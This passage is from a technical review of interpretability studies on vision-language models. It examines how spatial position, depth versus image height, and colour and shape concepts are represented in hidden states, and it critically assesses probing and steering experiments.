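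The 29.5% is high for an edit that should carry no information. The likely reason is the size of the edits. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own hidden state. They argue that subtracting the opposite ID brings the length back down. However, IDs from opposite sides of the image point in largely opposite directions, so subtracting one makes the edit longer:

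h′ = h + 5|h| (u(right) − u(left))

Here u is an ID scaled to length 1. In a perfect square grid, the edit for the two outermost columns is 7.1 to 9.5 times as long as h. Layers in these models rescale their input, so very little of the word's original content would remain. A random edit of similar size would largely erase the word, and losing the information about which object the question refers to will often change the model's answer.

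The comparison probably also favours the IDs a little. The reported rates for both the IDs and the random edits come from the three layers where steering with IDs worked best. If each random edit was a single vector, it was also shorter than the combined edit with two IDs.

With two possible answers, random guessing would swap about half of them, so 64% is weak evidence by itself. A test on 100 photos is more convincing because the answers shifted in the direction of the edit, which mere damage wouldn't cause. Moving an object word towards the rightmost ID made "right" more likely, and moving it towards the leftmost made "left" more likely, whichever answer was correct. Steering also worked better on object words than elsewhere. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it succeeded in 81% of cases on the object words and 48% on the words "left" and "right" in the question. In LLaVA 13B, the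 figures were 48% and 15%.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, ran a stricter test on ten models. They asked which quarter of a photo an object was in, and shifted the hidden state at the object's name by five times the difference between the average hidden states for two quarters, computed from other photos. At the best layer, this moved the answer to the intended quarter 8 to 33 percentage points more often than a random shift of equal length. Shifts along the wrong axis had an effect of at most about 3 points, and shifts on other words had an effect of less than 2. The effect was close to zero in the earliest layers of every model. It is therefore specific to the axis and the object's name, but much smaller than the headline figure from Kang and colleagues suggests.

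In eight of the ten models, the effect also nearly vanished when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Wang and Xu describe this as reasoning text blocking the route. But they measured the scores for the four options immediately after the prompt, when the model was about to start reasoning rather than answer. In three of the models, they repeated the edit at the point where the model gave its answer, and it again raised the score of the intended option.

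Steering can change a model's answer even when the model isn't using the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B about directions from the camera's point of view, first with the original images and then with a blank grey one. Accuracy on left–right questions fell from 82% to 49% without the original image, so the model had been using it. Accuracy on above–below questions was 59% with the image and 60% without it, and the model mostly defaulted to "above". Strengthening an "above–below" direction in the hidden states still raised accuracy by 21 points with the image and 19 without it, so the direction controlled the answer in both cases. This makes steering results for left and right easier to trust than those for above and below.

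Steering with spatial IDs has a further limit when the aim is to correct errors. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out that this method injects label information, because choosing the right ID requires knowing where the object is.

Kang and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on large edits. When LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B answered incorrectly, the positions read from the object words tended to be wrong too. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with an extra reward for correct spatial IDs. Its accuracy on COCO-Spatial rose from 77% to 91%, while the same training without the reward reached 85%. This was one comparison on one small model, but it suggests that the IDs help the model.

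### Following position from image to answer

Kang and colleagues studied the visual tokens and the words separately. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested whether changing one changes the other. They ran LLaVA-1.6 7B, InternVL3.5 8B and Pixtral 12B on simple scenes of two or three coloured shapes in a row or column.

Location IDs are computed much like spatial IDs. The average hidden state for objects of the same colour and shape is subtracted from each object's hidden state, and the remainders are averaged for each place. One set of location IDs comes from the visual tokens inside the object's outline, and another comes from the words that name it in the question. For three objects, the places are left, middle and right, or above, centre and below.

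Both sets of IDs predicted the places of objects in new scenes much better than IDs computed with shuffled labels. Song and colleagues then subtracted the reference object's state from the target's and projected the difference onto the left–right or above–below axis. The sign of the result usually gave the correct relation. Other axes at right angles to the correct one gave results close to chance, so the information lies mainly along the axis they found. (This control doesn't tell us whether the left–right and above–below axes are at right angles to each other.)

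The plots for three objects show "middle" between "left" and "right", but this again doesn't establish that the three places lie on a line. If the three IDs were equally far apart and otherwise unrelated, "middle" would still land exactly halfway along the line from "left" to "right". To tell the difference, we would need to know how far "middle" is from that line in the full space.

The interventions are more informative. Song and colleagues swapped the two objects in the image, then copied hidden states from one run to the other. Visual tokens mattered in the early to middle layers, object words in the middle layers, and the end of the prompt in the late layers. Kang and colleagues found the same sequence with photos.

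They also showed that the steps are connected. Replacing visual tokens changed the location information at the object words in later layers, as well as the final answer. The table shows how often the answer changed:

| Edit | LLaVA-1.6 7B | InternVL3.5 8B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visual tokens replaced, average over layers | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Only the objects and their strips replaced, average over layers | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
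| Location IDs exchanged at the object words, best layer | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |

The averages in the first two rows include late layers, where replacing visual tokens makes little difference, so we can't compare them directly with the last row. But the gap between the first two rows is large. Kelly Cui and colleagues found that swapping the strips above and below the objects was enough to change the answer in most of their models. In InternVL and Pixtral, much of the position information seems to lie even further from the objects, or the unedited tokens may outweigh the edited ones.

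Swapping the location IDs at the words had a much larger effect than random, shuffled or perpendicular edits of equal length. These controls make the result more convincing than the 64% from Kang and colleagues, although the scenes were also much simpler. The same kind of edit worked when the models were given a text description of the scene instead of an image, with peaks of 54–87%. It also worked in the language models that the three models were built from, which have no vision encoder, with peaks of 46–65%. A language model can therefore attach places to object names without images, and the vision-language model seems to reuse this ability.

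### Different questions take different routes

The studies of object words seem to contradict the finding by Kelly Cui and colleagues that editing visual tokens as late as layer 24 of 28 could still change Qwen2-VL 7B's answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* suggests that the results differ because the questions did. Kang and colleagues asked for a relation between two objects, while Kelly Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a square at a given place.

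The *Pathways* experiments used Qwen3-VL 4B and pairs of images with different correct answers. The researchers kept the visual tokens from one image but took the hidden states of the question, in every layer, from a run on the other. The model then had to follow either the image or the text:

| Question | Followed the text, simple shapes | Followed the text, photos |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
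| How are two objects related? | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Where is the object? | 0% | 89.9% |

The model used the words to answer questions about relations, but used the visual tokens directly to name an object. In the last row, the route for the same question changed completely when the researchers switched from simple test images to photos, so findings from simple images may not hold for photos.

For the colour questions, Kelly Cui and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one from a run with a different image and question. Up to layer 19, this had no effect on Qwen2-VL 7B. In layers 20–22, the model named the colour at the copied place in the original image. From layer 23 onwards, it named the copied colour. So the model first identifies the relevant place, then retrieves the colour from it. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar process, in which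 one group of attention heads finds the position of the target object and another uses it to retrieve the object's features.

For left–right questions, a clear "left" direction in the visual tokens of a late layer may have no influence on the answer, because the model has already copied the object's position to the words that name it.

### Which object is the reference?

The answer to a question about two objects' relative position depends on which object the question asks about, as well as where both objects are. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" and "Is the cat to the left or right of the dog?" have opposite answers for the same photo. If the image comes before the question, the visual tokens are identical for both questions, so analyzing those tokens alone can't explain how the model tells the questions apart.

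Models often get an object's position wrong. On photos from What's Up, LLaVA-1.6 7B answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, but it got both a question and its reversed version right in only 81.0% of pairs.

Song and colleagues looked for a direction that marks an object's role in the question. They took the hidden state of an object's name when the object was the target (the dog in the first question above) and subtracted the name's hidden state when the object was the reference. They averaged over two phrasings, one naming the target first and the other naming the reference first, so that word order wouldn't influence the result. The differences for new objects pointed in much the same direction as the average.

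The correct answer was less likely after reversing this role signal than after random edits of the same length, mostly in the early to middle layers. Strengthening the signal reduced errors. Song and colleagues used synthetic scenes to choose the layer and strength of the edit, then applied it to photos from What's Up without further tuning. The table shows how often the models answered both versions of a question correctly.

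| Model | Without edit | With stronger role signal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 70.6% | 73.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 69.1% | 72.3% |

These gains are small, but unlike steering with spatial IDs, the edit doesn't require knowing the answer. It only requires knowing which object is the target, and that is given in the question. The improvement also fits the earlier finding that models often give the same relation when the objects in a question are swapped. Some of their left–right errors probably come from mixing up the two objects' roles, even when they have located both objects correctly.

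## How is depth represented, and why does "far" overlap with "up"?

The position codes in these models give rows and columns, but the input doesn't include an object's distance from the camera. A model has to infer depth from the picture, and one of the easiest clues is how high an object appears in it. Many models make more mistakes when this clue is misleading, and their internal directions for "far" and "above" overlap. It is less clear how much of that overlap comes from the models and how much from the photos researchers used to measure it.

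### Why farther objects appear higher

Suppose a level camera stands at height H above a flat floor. A point on the floor at distance Z appears below the horizon by

y = f H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the camera is 1.5 metres up, a point 2 metres away appears 750 pixels below the horizon. At 3 metres it is 500 pixels below, and at 6 metres only 250. Objects on the floor therefore rise towards the horizon as they get farther away. People use this clue too.

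The rule breaks down when objects don't share a surface below the camera. For a point at height h above the floor, H − h replaces H in the formula. If the point is higher than the camera, y becomes negative, so the farther of two ceiling lamps appears lower. On both floors and ceilings, farther objects appear closer to the horizon.

Min and colleagues call a depth question "consistent" if the centre of the farther object is higher in the image, and "counter" if it is lower. They set aside cases where the two centres differ by less than 5% of the image height. EmbSpatial-Bench has 976 consistent questions and 129 counter ones, and the depth part of CV-Bench has 363 and 65. The rule "higher means farther" would therefore be right for 88% of these questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and 85% in CV-Bench. If training photos follow a similar pattern, a model can get most depth questions right by learning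 only this rule.

### How much accuracy drops on counter examples

Min and colleagues tested three small models before and after fine-tuning them on up to 2 million spatial questions. They also tested Qwen3-VL 235B and RoboRefer 2B, a robotics model that shares a base with NVILA-Lite 2B. RoboRefer's training data contained more than 20 million samples, some with depth measurements.

| Model | EmbSpatial, consistent | EmbSpatial, counter | CV-Bench, consistent | CV-Bench, counter |
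|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| Molmo 7B, 2M samples | 65.3% | 39.5% | 90.6% | 72.3% |
| NVILA-Lite 2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| NVILA-Lite 2B, 2M samples | 60.7% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 2M samples | 60.9% | 24.0% | 62.0% | 53.8% |
| RoboRefer 2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |

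Every model did worse on counter examples. According to the paper's abstract, the bias grows with more training data, but the table only partly supports this. Between the base models and the versions trained on 2 million samples, the gap grew clearly in one of six comparisons (Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial) and shrank in four. Smaller amounts of data sometimes widened the gap. NVILA's gap on EmbSpatial rose from 22 to 42 points after 80,000 samples before falling to 20. CV-Bench has only 65 counter questions, so differences of a few points there mean little.

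The gaps don't prove that height causes the errors, because counter examples could be harder for other reasons, such as one object partly hiding another. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of rendered scenes in a square corridor. Each scene has two objects at fixed depths, and each object can sit at any of 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling. Moving an object between these positions can change its height in the image without changing which object is farther.

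The score is the average probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so guessing yields 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 0.78 on consistent layouts and 0.36 on counter ones, which is good evidence that it relies on height. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-VL 235B (0.95 and 0.88) and RoboRefer (0.82 and 0.77). When Min and colleagues scored plain yes-or-no answers, GPT-5.2 got 67% of consistent and 55% of counter questions right in its default mode, but 98% and 92% with reasoning turned on.

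A high score in the tunnel doesn't require much understanding of 3D space either. Because the corridor is symmetrical, a model could get many layouts right by treating objects closer to the centre of the image as farther away. It could also use size. In a version of the test where the farther object could be larger than the nearer one, fine-tuned Molmo's score fell from 0.89 with the most helpful sizes to 0.64 with the most misleading ones.

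### Measuring the overlap between "far" and "above"

To look for the same confusion inside the models, Min and colleagues averaged their delta vectors (the change in the hidden state when a question's two objects swap places) for each relation and computed an entanglement index:

E = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

For example, take these averages:

above = (1, 0)
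below = (−1, 0)
far = (0.6, 0.8)
close = (−0.6, −0.8)

The first two cosines are 0.6 and the last two are −0.6, so the index is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.6. If "far" were (0, 1) and "close" were (0, −1), the index would be 0. The index is roughly the cosine of the angle between the height and depth axes, because delta vectors for opposite relations are nearly opposite. An index of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

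The table shows the index next to axis coherence, which measures how well the individual delta vectors on an axis agree.

| Model | Left–right coherence | Above–below coherence | Far–close coherence | Entanglement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Molmo 7B, 2M samples | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| NVILA-Lite 2B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| NVILA-Lite 2B, 2M samples | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
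| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 2M samples | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| RoboRefer 2B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Depth is the least coherent axis in every model, and it always partly overlaps with height, with an angle of about 57 to 74 degrees between the two axes. The left–right axis is nearly perpendicular to both.

The index predicts a model's errors poorly, though. Molmo has the lowest index of the three base models but the largest gap on EmbSpatial. Fine-tuning NVILA on 2 million samples cut its CV-Bench gap from 34 points to 3 but left its index unchanged.

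Depth coherence does better. When Min and colleagues measured it in the tunnel, it correlated with accuracy on counter examples in both EmbSpatial (0.76) and CV-Bench (0.80). But most of the models compared are versions of the same three, and a model that is simply better at depth would probably score higher on both coherence and accuracy.

There is also a problem with how to interpret a positive index, because a model could have one without confusing height and depth at all. Suppose it stores them on perpendicular axes and keeps track of both, whichever one the question is about. In EmbSpatial, the far object is higher in 81% of the questions and lower in 11%. The average delta vector for "far" would then contain one full depth step plus about 0.7 of a height step. If the two steps are equally long, its cosine with "above" is

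0.7 / √(1² + 0.7²) = 0.57

This is higher than any index in the table. The photos could explain much of the overlap, though not necessarily all of it, because a real model may store height more weakly when the question is about depth. The tunnel scenes have equal numbers of consistent and counter examples, so averaging over them would cancel the height steps, but the published index comes from the EmbSpatial photos.

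The PCA plots have a similar weakness. In the base NVILA model, the depth vectors bunch near the origin, and after fine-tuning they spread out but overlap with the height vectors. In RoboRefer and Qwen3-VL 235B, the three axes form separate clusters, each along its own component. However, PCA favours the directions with the most variance, so depth vectors that barely align with one another could bunch near the origin even if the depth axis were perpendicular to height. The axes can also form separate clusters without being perpendicular. RoboRefer's index of 0.36 corresponds to 69 degrees, and the index for Qwen3-VL 235B fluctuates between 0.3 and 0.7 in its upper layers.

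### Moving an object word up changes depth answers

Kang and colleagues avoid the problem with natural photos by deriving their spatial IDs from synthetic images in which higher objects aren't farther away. They steered object words in LLaVA-1.5 7B with IDs from different rows and measured the effect on answers about height and depth. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. Vertical steering didn't affect the model's left–right answers, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the change in depth answers.

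This shows that height information can influence depth answers, but in the opposite direction from what perspective predicts. When two objects stand on the same floor, the one higher in the image is usually behind. Kang and colleagues also compared where the four words fall along the spatial axes, but the paper's text places "above" near "behind", while the figure caption places it near "front". The experiment is therefore evidence that height and depth are linked in one model, but not that the model learned the perspective rule.

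### Does the clue come from the encoder's row numbers?

If a model judges depth by height, it needs information about each patch's height. Enhao Cui and colleagues tested whether this information comes from the vision encoder's position code by mirroring the code's row numbers, as they had done with the column numbers for left and right. They used 314 depth questions from CV-Bench. The last two columns below split the answers by whether they followed the "higher means farther" rule before the mirroring, leaving out cases where the objects' heights were too similar.

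| Model and edit | All answers changed | Changed, had followed the rule | Changed, had gone against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, rows mirrored | 43.9% | 51.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, columns mirrored | 19.7% | 16.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, rows mirrored | 37.3% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, columns mirrored | 27.1% | 20.2% | 51.4% |

Mirroring the rows mostly changed answers that had followed the rule, which is expected if the model gets height from the row numbers. Mirroring the visual tokens' row numbers in the language model changed only about 6% of answers. The overall difference between the row and column mirrors was 24 points in the 7B model but only 10 in the 3B model, so the evidence from the 3B model is weaker.

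It is safer to conclude that the model needs an intact row code to use the clue than that the mirror simply reverses its sense of depth. Shifting or shuffling the rows also pushed answers away from the rule. In the 7B model, 94% of the answers that these edits changed named the higher object as closer, compared with 95% for the mirror. Most of the original answers had followed the rule, so almost any edit that disturbed them would move them in this direction.

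About half of the rule-following answers also did not change under the mirror, whereas the column mirror changed nearly all of the 7B model's left–right answers. Depth judgments probably have other support, such as the objects' sizes or what the patches show. According to Enhao Cui and colleagues, Zou and Marttinen (2026) found that the correct depth order can still be read from the visual tokens when the model's answer follows a misleading clue. Some errors may therefore come from how the model chooses between clues rather than from a lack of depth information.

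The pattern did not replicate on EmbSpatial, where the row mirror changed 56% of the 7B model's rule-following answers and 54% of the others. For the 3B model, it changed 53% and 48%. The EmbSpatial analysis compared the objects' bottom edges, while the CV-Bench analysis compared their centres. EmbSpatial questions also have four options, and the mirror disrupted many correct answers. We don't know which of these matters, so the CV-Bench result may not apply to depth questions in general.

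It is also debatable whether these models overuse the clue. On the CV-Bench questions where the clue gives a clear prediction, Qwen2.5-VL 7B followed it 84.9% of the time, and the clue was correct equally often. The model therefore uses the clue at about the right rate, but often on the wrong questions.

### Robot models seem to represent 3D position

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports much tidier results. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. MolmoBot, the study's main subject, connects a vision-language model to a second network that generates the movements. The vision-language part gets no readings from the robot's joints, so it has to infer positions from camera images.

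The researchers moved the simulated arm and the target object to many places and trained linear probes to predict their coordinates. In houses left out of the training data, the probes explained 92% of the variance in the gripper's position and 75% of the variance in the target's. Three dimensions were enough for each. Moving an object shifted the internal vectors by a nearly proportional distance and roughly preserved angles. The model's map of position is therefore approximately Euclidean, like a rotated and rescaled copy of physical space.

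Although the distance from the gripper to the target is a single number, the model represents it along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 cm and another for 15 to 70 cm. The two directions had a cosine of 0.04, compared with 0.95 in simulated data that had only one distance direction, so splitting the range doesn't produce perpendicular directions by itself. When the researchers erased 32 directions that carried the far range, the probe for far distances stopped working, but the probe for near distances still explained 71% of the variance.

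### Robot training, viewpoint or method?

These results conflict less with the overlap between "far" and "above" than they seem to. A probe can read depth perfectly even when the two axes overlap. In the earlier example, "above" was (1, 0) and "far" was (0.6, 0.8), so a probe that reads only the second number detects depth and ignores height. The probes' accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the axes are entangled. The preserved angles are stronger evidence against it, because axes 53 degrees apart would distort the map. But those angles describe where the gripper or target is, while delta vectors describe how a model's state changes with the answer to a question, so the same model could have an accurate map and still answer depth questions badly.

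The gripper result is also the more informative of the two. The target's height is constant within each scene, so it appears higher in the image when it is farther away, just as objects on a floor do. A model could therefore locate the target on the table from its position in the image alone. That shortcut is less useful for the gripper, which also moved up and down.

Viewpoint could matter because MolmoBot has both a wrist camera and an external camera, and two views contain depth information that a single photo lacks. Robot training could matter because a small error in depth can make a grasp fail, while a model that answers questions about photos can do well with a rough rule. RoboRefer's results fit this idea, since it has the most coherent depth axis in the table above, but its training differed from NVILA's in several ways.

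The most useful comparison would be to run the same probes on MolmoBot's vision-language model before and after robot training, with one camera and with two. Measuring delta vectors on the same scenes would show how much of the difference comes from the method. The geometry also appears in two other robot models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. In recordings of real robots, probes on all three models explained 78–92% of the variance in gripper position, and the split between near and far distances appeared again.

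### What "front" and "behind" mean in tabletop photos

The front–behind axis in Li and colleagues' cross may represent height in the image, because their photos show objects on a table and the perspective formula applies to a tabletop as well as a floor. Suppose the camera is 50 cm above the table and f is again 1,000. The base of an object 1 metre away is then 500 pixels below the horizon, and the base of one 1.25 metres away is 400 pixels below it. That 100-pixel difference is about three and a half visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. Tilting the camera down changes these numbers, but the base of the farther object is still higher in the image.

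The entanglement index can't show whether the front–behind axis represents depth, height or a mixture, because it comes from the end of the prompt, not the visual tokens. Researchers could separate depth from height with new photos in which the nearer object stands on a box, so that it appears higher than the one behind it. A depth vector would keep its direction in these photos, while a height vector would reverse. They could also build an above–below vector from objects on shelves at the same distance from the camera, then measure its cosine with the front–behind vector. A cosine near 1 would mean that the front–behind axis mostly encodes height in the image.

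## How are colours and shapes arranged, and does their overlap predict errors?

Colour and shape are easier to separate than depth and height, because researchers can draw a red square and a blue square that are otherwise identical. Savietto and colleagues (ICML 2026) used such drawings to study Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They averaged visual tokens to find a direction for each colour, and these directions also work on photographs. Switching tokens from one colour's direction to another's changed the colour in the model's answer in 85–96% of attempts, but shapes were much harder to change. The models also made more mistakes when objects had similar vectors, though the similarity may not be the cause.

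### Three ways to find "red"

One way to find a direction for "red" is to train a probe to detect whether an image contains anything red. An image has 256 visual tokens in these models, so the probe has to combine them. It uses a single trained vector u, in three steps:

1. Score each token h by its dot product with u.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for higher scores.
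3. Average the scores using these weights, and convert the result into a probability.

After training, the direction of u is the candidate for "red".

The second method is the PCA filter described earlier. For N colours and N shapes, it keeps only 2N − 2 principal components of the probe vectors, or 10 when there are six colours and six shapes.

The third method trains nothing. It averages the tokens of a concept and subtracts the global mean.

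The probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the averages came from images with a single shape on a white background, so any difference in the results could come partly from the images.

### Turning red objects blue

Savietto and colleagues change red to blue with the same edit as for the red rose. They remove each token's component along the red direction r and add an equal amount along the blue direction b.

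If r = (1, 0) and b = (−0.2, 0.98), their cosine is −0.2, the average for six centred colours. A token at (5, 1) has a red reading of 5 and a blue reading of about 0. The edit moves it to (−1, 5.9), where its red reading is −1 and its blue reading is about 6.

The edit is larger for tokens with a higher red reading, and a token with a reading of 0 doesn't change. This makes it more selective than the method in *Line of Sight*, which adds the same vector to every visual token.

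However, a token without any red may still have a nonzero reading, because the formula for concept vectors subtracts the global mean instead of projecting it out. In the earlier example, with a global mean of (4, 0, 0) and a concept mean of (5, −1, 0), the reading along the concept vector is 2.8 for an average token and 4.2 for a typical token of the concept. The edit would change the average token two-thirds as much as the typical concept token. If the formula projected out the mean, the readings would be 0 and 1. The test described next only involves asking for the main object's colour, so it wouldn't detect a background that had also turned blue.

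The researchers collected 60 photos, ten for each of six colours, and asked the model to name the object's colour in one word. They kept the photos that the model got right and tried to change each colour to each of the other five. They counted an edit as successful if the model named the new colour.

| Source of the colour vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
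| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probes restricted by PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Averages minus the global mean | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The score would be 0% without an edit, and 20% if the edit switched the answer to one of the other five colours at random. The averages score far above 20% in every model, even though they come from drawings with a single shade of each colour. This is the strongest result in the paper because it shows that a direction from such simple images also works on photos with shadows and mixed shades.

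The tables don't include random directions of the same length. The failed probes partly make up for this, since they show that applying the same formula along an arbitrary direction isn't enough.

### Why accurate probes can fail to steer

In all three models, the colour probes were at least 99.3% accurate on new scenes, but two of the three sets of probes failed almost completely at steering. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes rely on shortcuts, meaning directions that separate the training examples but have little to do with how the model uses colour.

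A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that tokens with and without red differ by 2 along one direction and by only 0.2 along another. Within each group, tokens vary a lot along the first direction, with a standard deviation of 2, and very little along the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation is normally distributed, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance:

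weights = (2 / 2², 0.2 / 0.05²) = (0.5, 80)

This probe depends almost entirely on the second direction and is right 98% of the time, compared with 69% for a probe that uses only the first. But the difference between the groups is (2, 0.2), which is at 84 degrees to the probe's direction, so editing a token along that direction would leave nearly all of the difference between red and not red unchanged.

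Experiments on language models have found the same pattern. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained regression probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. They took the hidden state for one person's name and replaced its value along the probe's direction with another person's value. With an ordinary regression probe, this edit did not bring the model's prediction of the birth decade any closer to the second person's.

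A penalty on large weights made the probe less accurate but much better at steering. The weight on each principal component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a component with almost no variance can get a huge weight because of a tiny, accidental covariance. With a well-chosen penalty, the edit roughly halved the error in the predicted decade. The probe's direction was then 26 degrees from one trained directly on the effects of edits, compared with 85 degrees for the ordinary probe.

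Testing a probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the ordinary probe predicted better than the penalised one even on held-out sequences, but editing along its direction had almost no effect. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that Savietto and colleagues' probes can steer the model.

The comparison between probes and averages may also be misleading because the steering formula moves a token by an amount that depends on its reading along the chosen direction. If tokens have small readings along the probe's direction, the edit is small too, and a larger one might have worked. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided this problem by adjusting the edits so that they all disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. They tested a range of directions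 between a probe and the difference between two averages. In all three of their language models, including Gemma 3 12B with text input, the best direction for steering truthfulness and sentiment was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detecting them was.

These studies make the shortcut explanation plausible, but they don't show that it is correct for colour probes. Savietto and colleagues trained their probes in small steps and stopped early, which usually limits the weight on directions with little variance. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring how much the visual tokens vary along each probe's direction and comparing the methods again with edits of equal size.

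### Why restricting the probes helps

Restricting the probes to 10 dimensions makes them more like averages. Six of the 36 probes are for red objects and six are for squares. If each probe has its own random errors, what the red probes share is more reliable than any single probe. The 36 vectors span at most 35 dimensions after centring, so keeping 10 would remove about 70% of errors spread evenly across those dimensions. An error shared by all the red probes would remain, which may be why the restricted probes are still much worse than averages in Qwen and Gemma.

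(This argument is for the 36 combinations. Six colour vectors span only five dimensions after centring, so keeping all five would do nothing except subtract the mean.)

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used a different restriction in four language models. They estimated which directions in the hidden states had the largest effect on later output, then trained probes within the top 128. The median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This method chooses dimensions more directly than the PCA restriction because it measures the model's response. The PCA restriction assumes that colour and shape add up, then keeps whatever the probes have in common.

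### Turning red squares into blue triangles

Changing a combination of colour and shape is harder than changing a colour alone, because both properties have to change together. Savietto and colleagues made scenes that contain object A and object C but not object B, for example a red square and a green star but no blue triangle. The three objects never share a colour or shape. After an edit from A to B, they asked the model about each object separately and counted the edit as a success only if the answers were that B was present, A was absent and C was still present.

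The table includes a second kind of probe, which averages all the image's tokens with equal weight before it looks for the combination.

| Source of the combination vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probes restricted by PCA | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Equal-weight probes | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Equal-weight probes restricted by PCA | 37.8% | 3.0% | 20.8% |
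| Averages minus the global mean | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The score without an edit would again be 0%, because the researchers used only scenes that the model described correctly. Random guessing on the three yes-or-no questions would succeed 12.5% of the time.

In Qwen, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it steered the model. The original probes detected combinations in new images with 99.9% accuracy but never steered successfully. The equal-weight probes were only 88.3% accurate, yet they succeeded in more than half of the attempts. Restricting the equal-weight probes to 10 dimensions made them worse, so the restriction doesn't always help.

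The test for unwanted changes is fairly lenient, because C shares nothing with A. The scenes also contained other objects, some with A's colour or shape, and the three questions don't check whether the edit changed those. An edit that turns red squares into blue triangles may well change a red circle too, because the circle shares the square's colour.

### Why is InternVL different?

InternVL is the only model in which restricted probes outperform averages, by 92.0% to 88.4% for colours and 46.8% to 35.9% for combinations. Savietto and colleagues don't explain why. The difference for colours is small, so the main puzzle is why averages work so much better for colours than for combinations.

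Averaging may lose more information about shape in InternVL than in the other models. A token from the middle of a square can look just like one from the middle of a circle, and only tokens near the edge show the difference. The vision encoder can spread information about the outline to the other tokens, but if InternVL's does less of this, an average over the whole object would contain little about its shape. The original probes could still use the few informative tokens, because they weight some tokens more than others.

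Two results fit this idea. InternVL's equal-weight probes detected combinations with only 73.2% accuracy, compared with 88–89% for the other two models. InternVL's averages also almost never changed a shape in photos. Neither result is conclusive. The idea is easy to test by averaging only the tokens along each object's edge.

The best steering direction may sometimes lie between a probe's direction and the difference of averages. Sadeghi and Becker found such a direction for sentiment, with an effect 27–56% stronger than that of the difference of averages. But most of this advantage depended on the texts they used, and it shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

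### Changing shapes in photographs

For shapes, the researchers used photos with questions such as "What shape is the sign?" and again kept only the questions the model answered correctly. The best success rates were 19.7% in Qwen and 25.8% in Gemma, both using averages, and 22.0% in InternVL using restricted probes. InternVL's averages reached only 1.1%.

These totals depend heavily on which shapes are in the photos. With averages, 86% of the edits to Qwen's tokens succeeded when the photo showed a star and 68% when it showed a heart, but only 1% when it showed a square or a circle. Squares and circles made up about two-thirds of the original 297 photos. If all the shapes counted equally, Qwen's success rate would be about 32%.

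Savietto and colleagues suggest that the drawn shapes are too different from shapes in photos. A round swimming pool doesn't look much like a circle on a white background, and being "round" is different from being a circle. The success with stars and hearts is consistent with this, since a star in a photo is often a printed or drawn symbol. Colour is less affected because a red drawing and a red flower can share almost the same pixel values.

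Averages can work better for some concepts than others. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six vision-language models using differences between averages of the last token's hidden state. At the best layer, the mean success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects such as cats and apples, and about 25% for both visual styles and abstract concepts such as justice. They didn't test colours or shapes.

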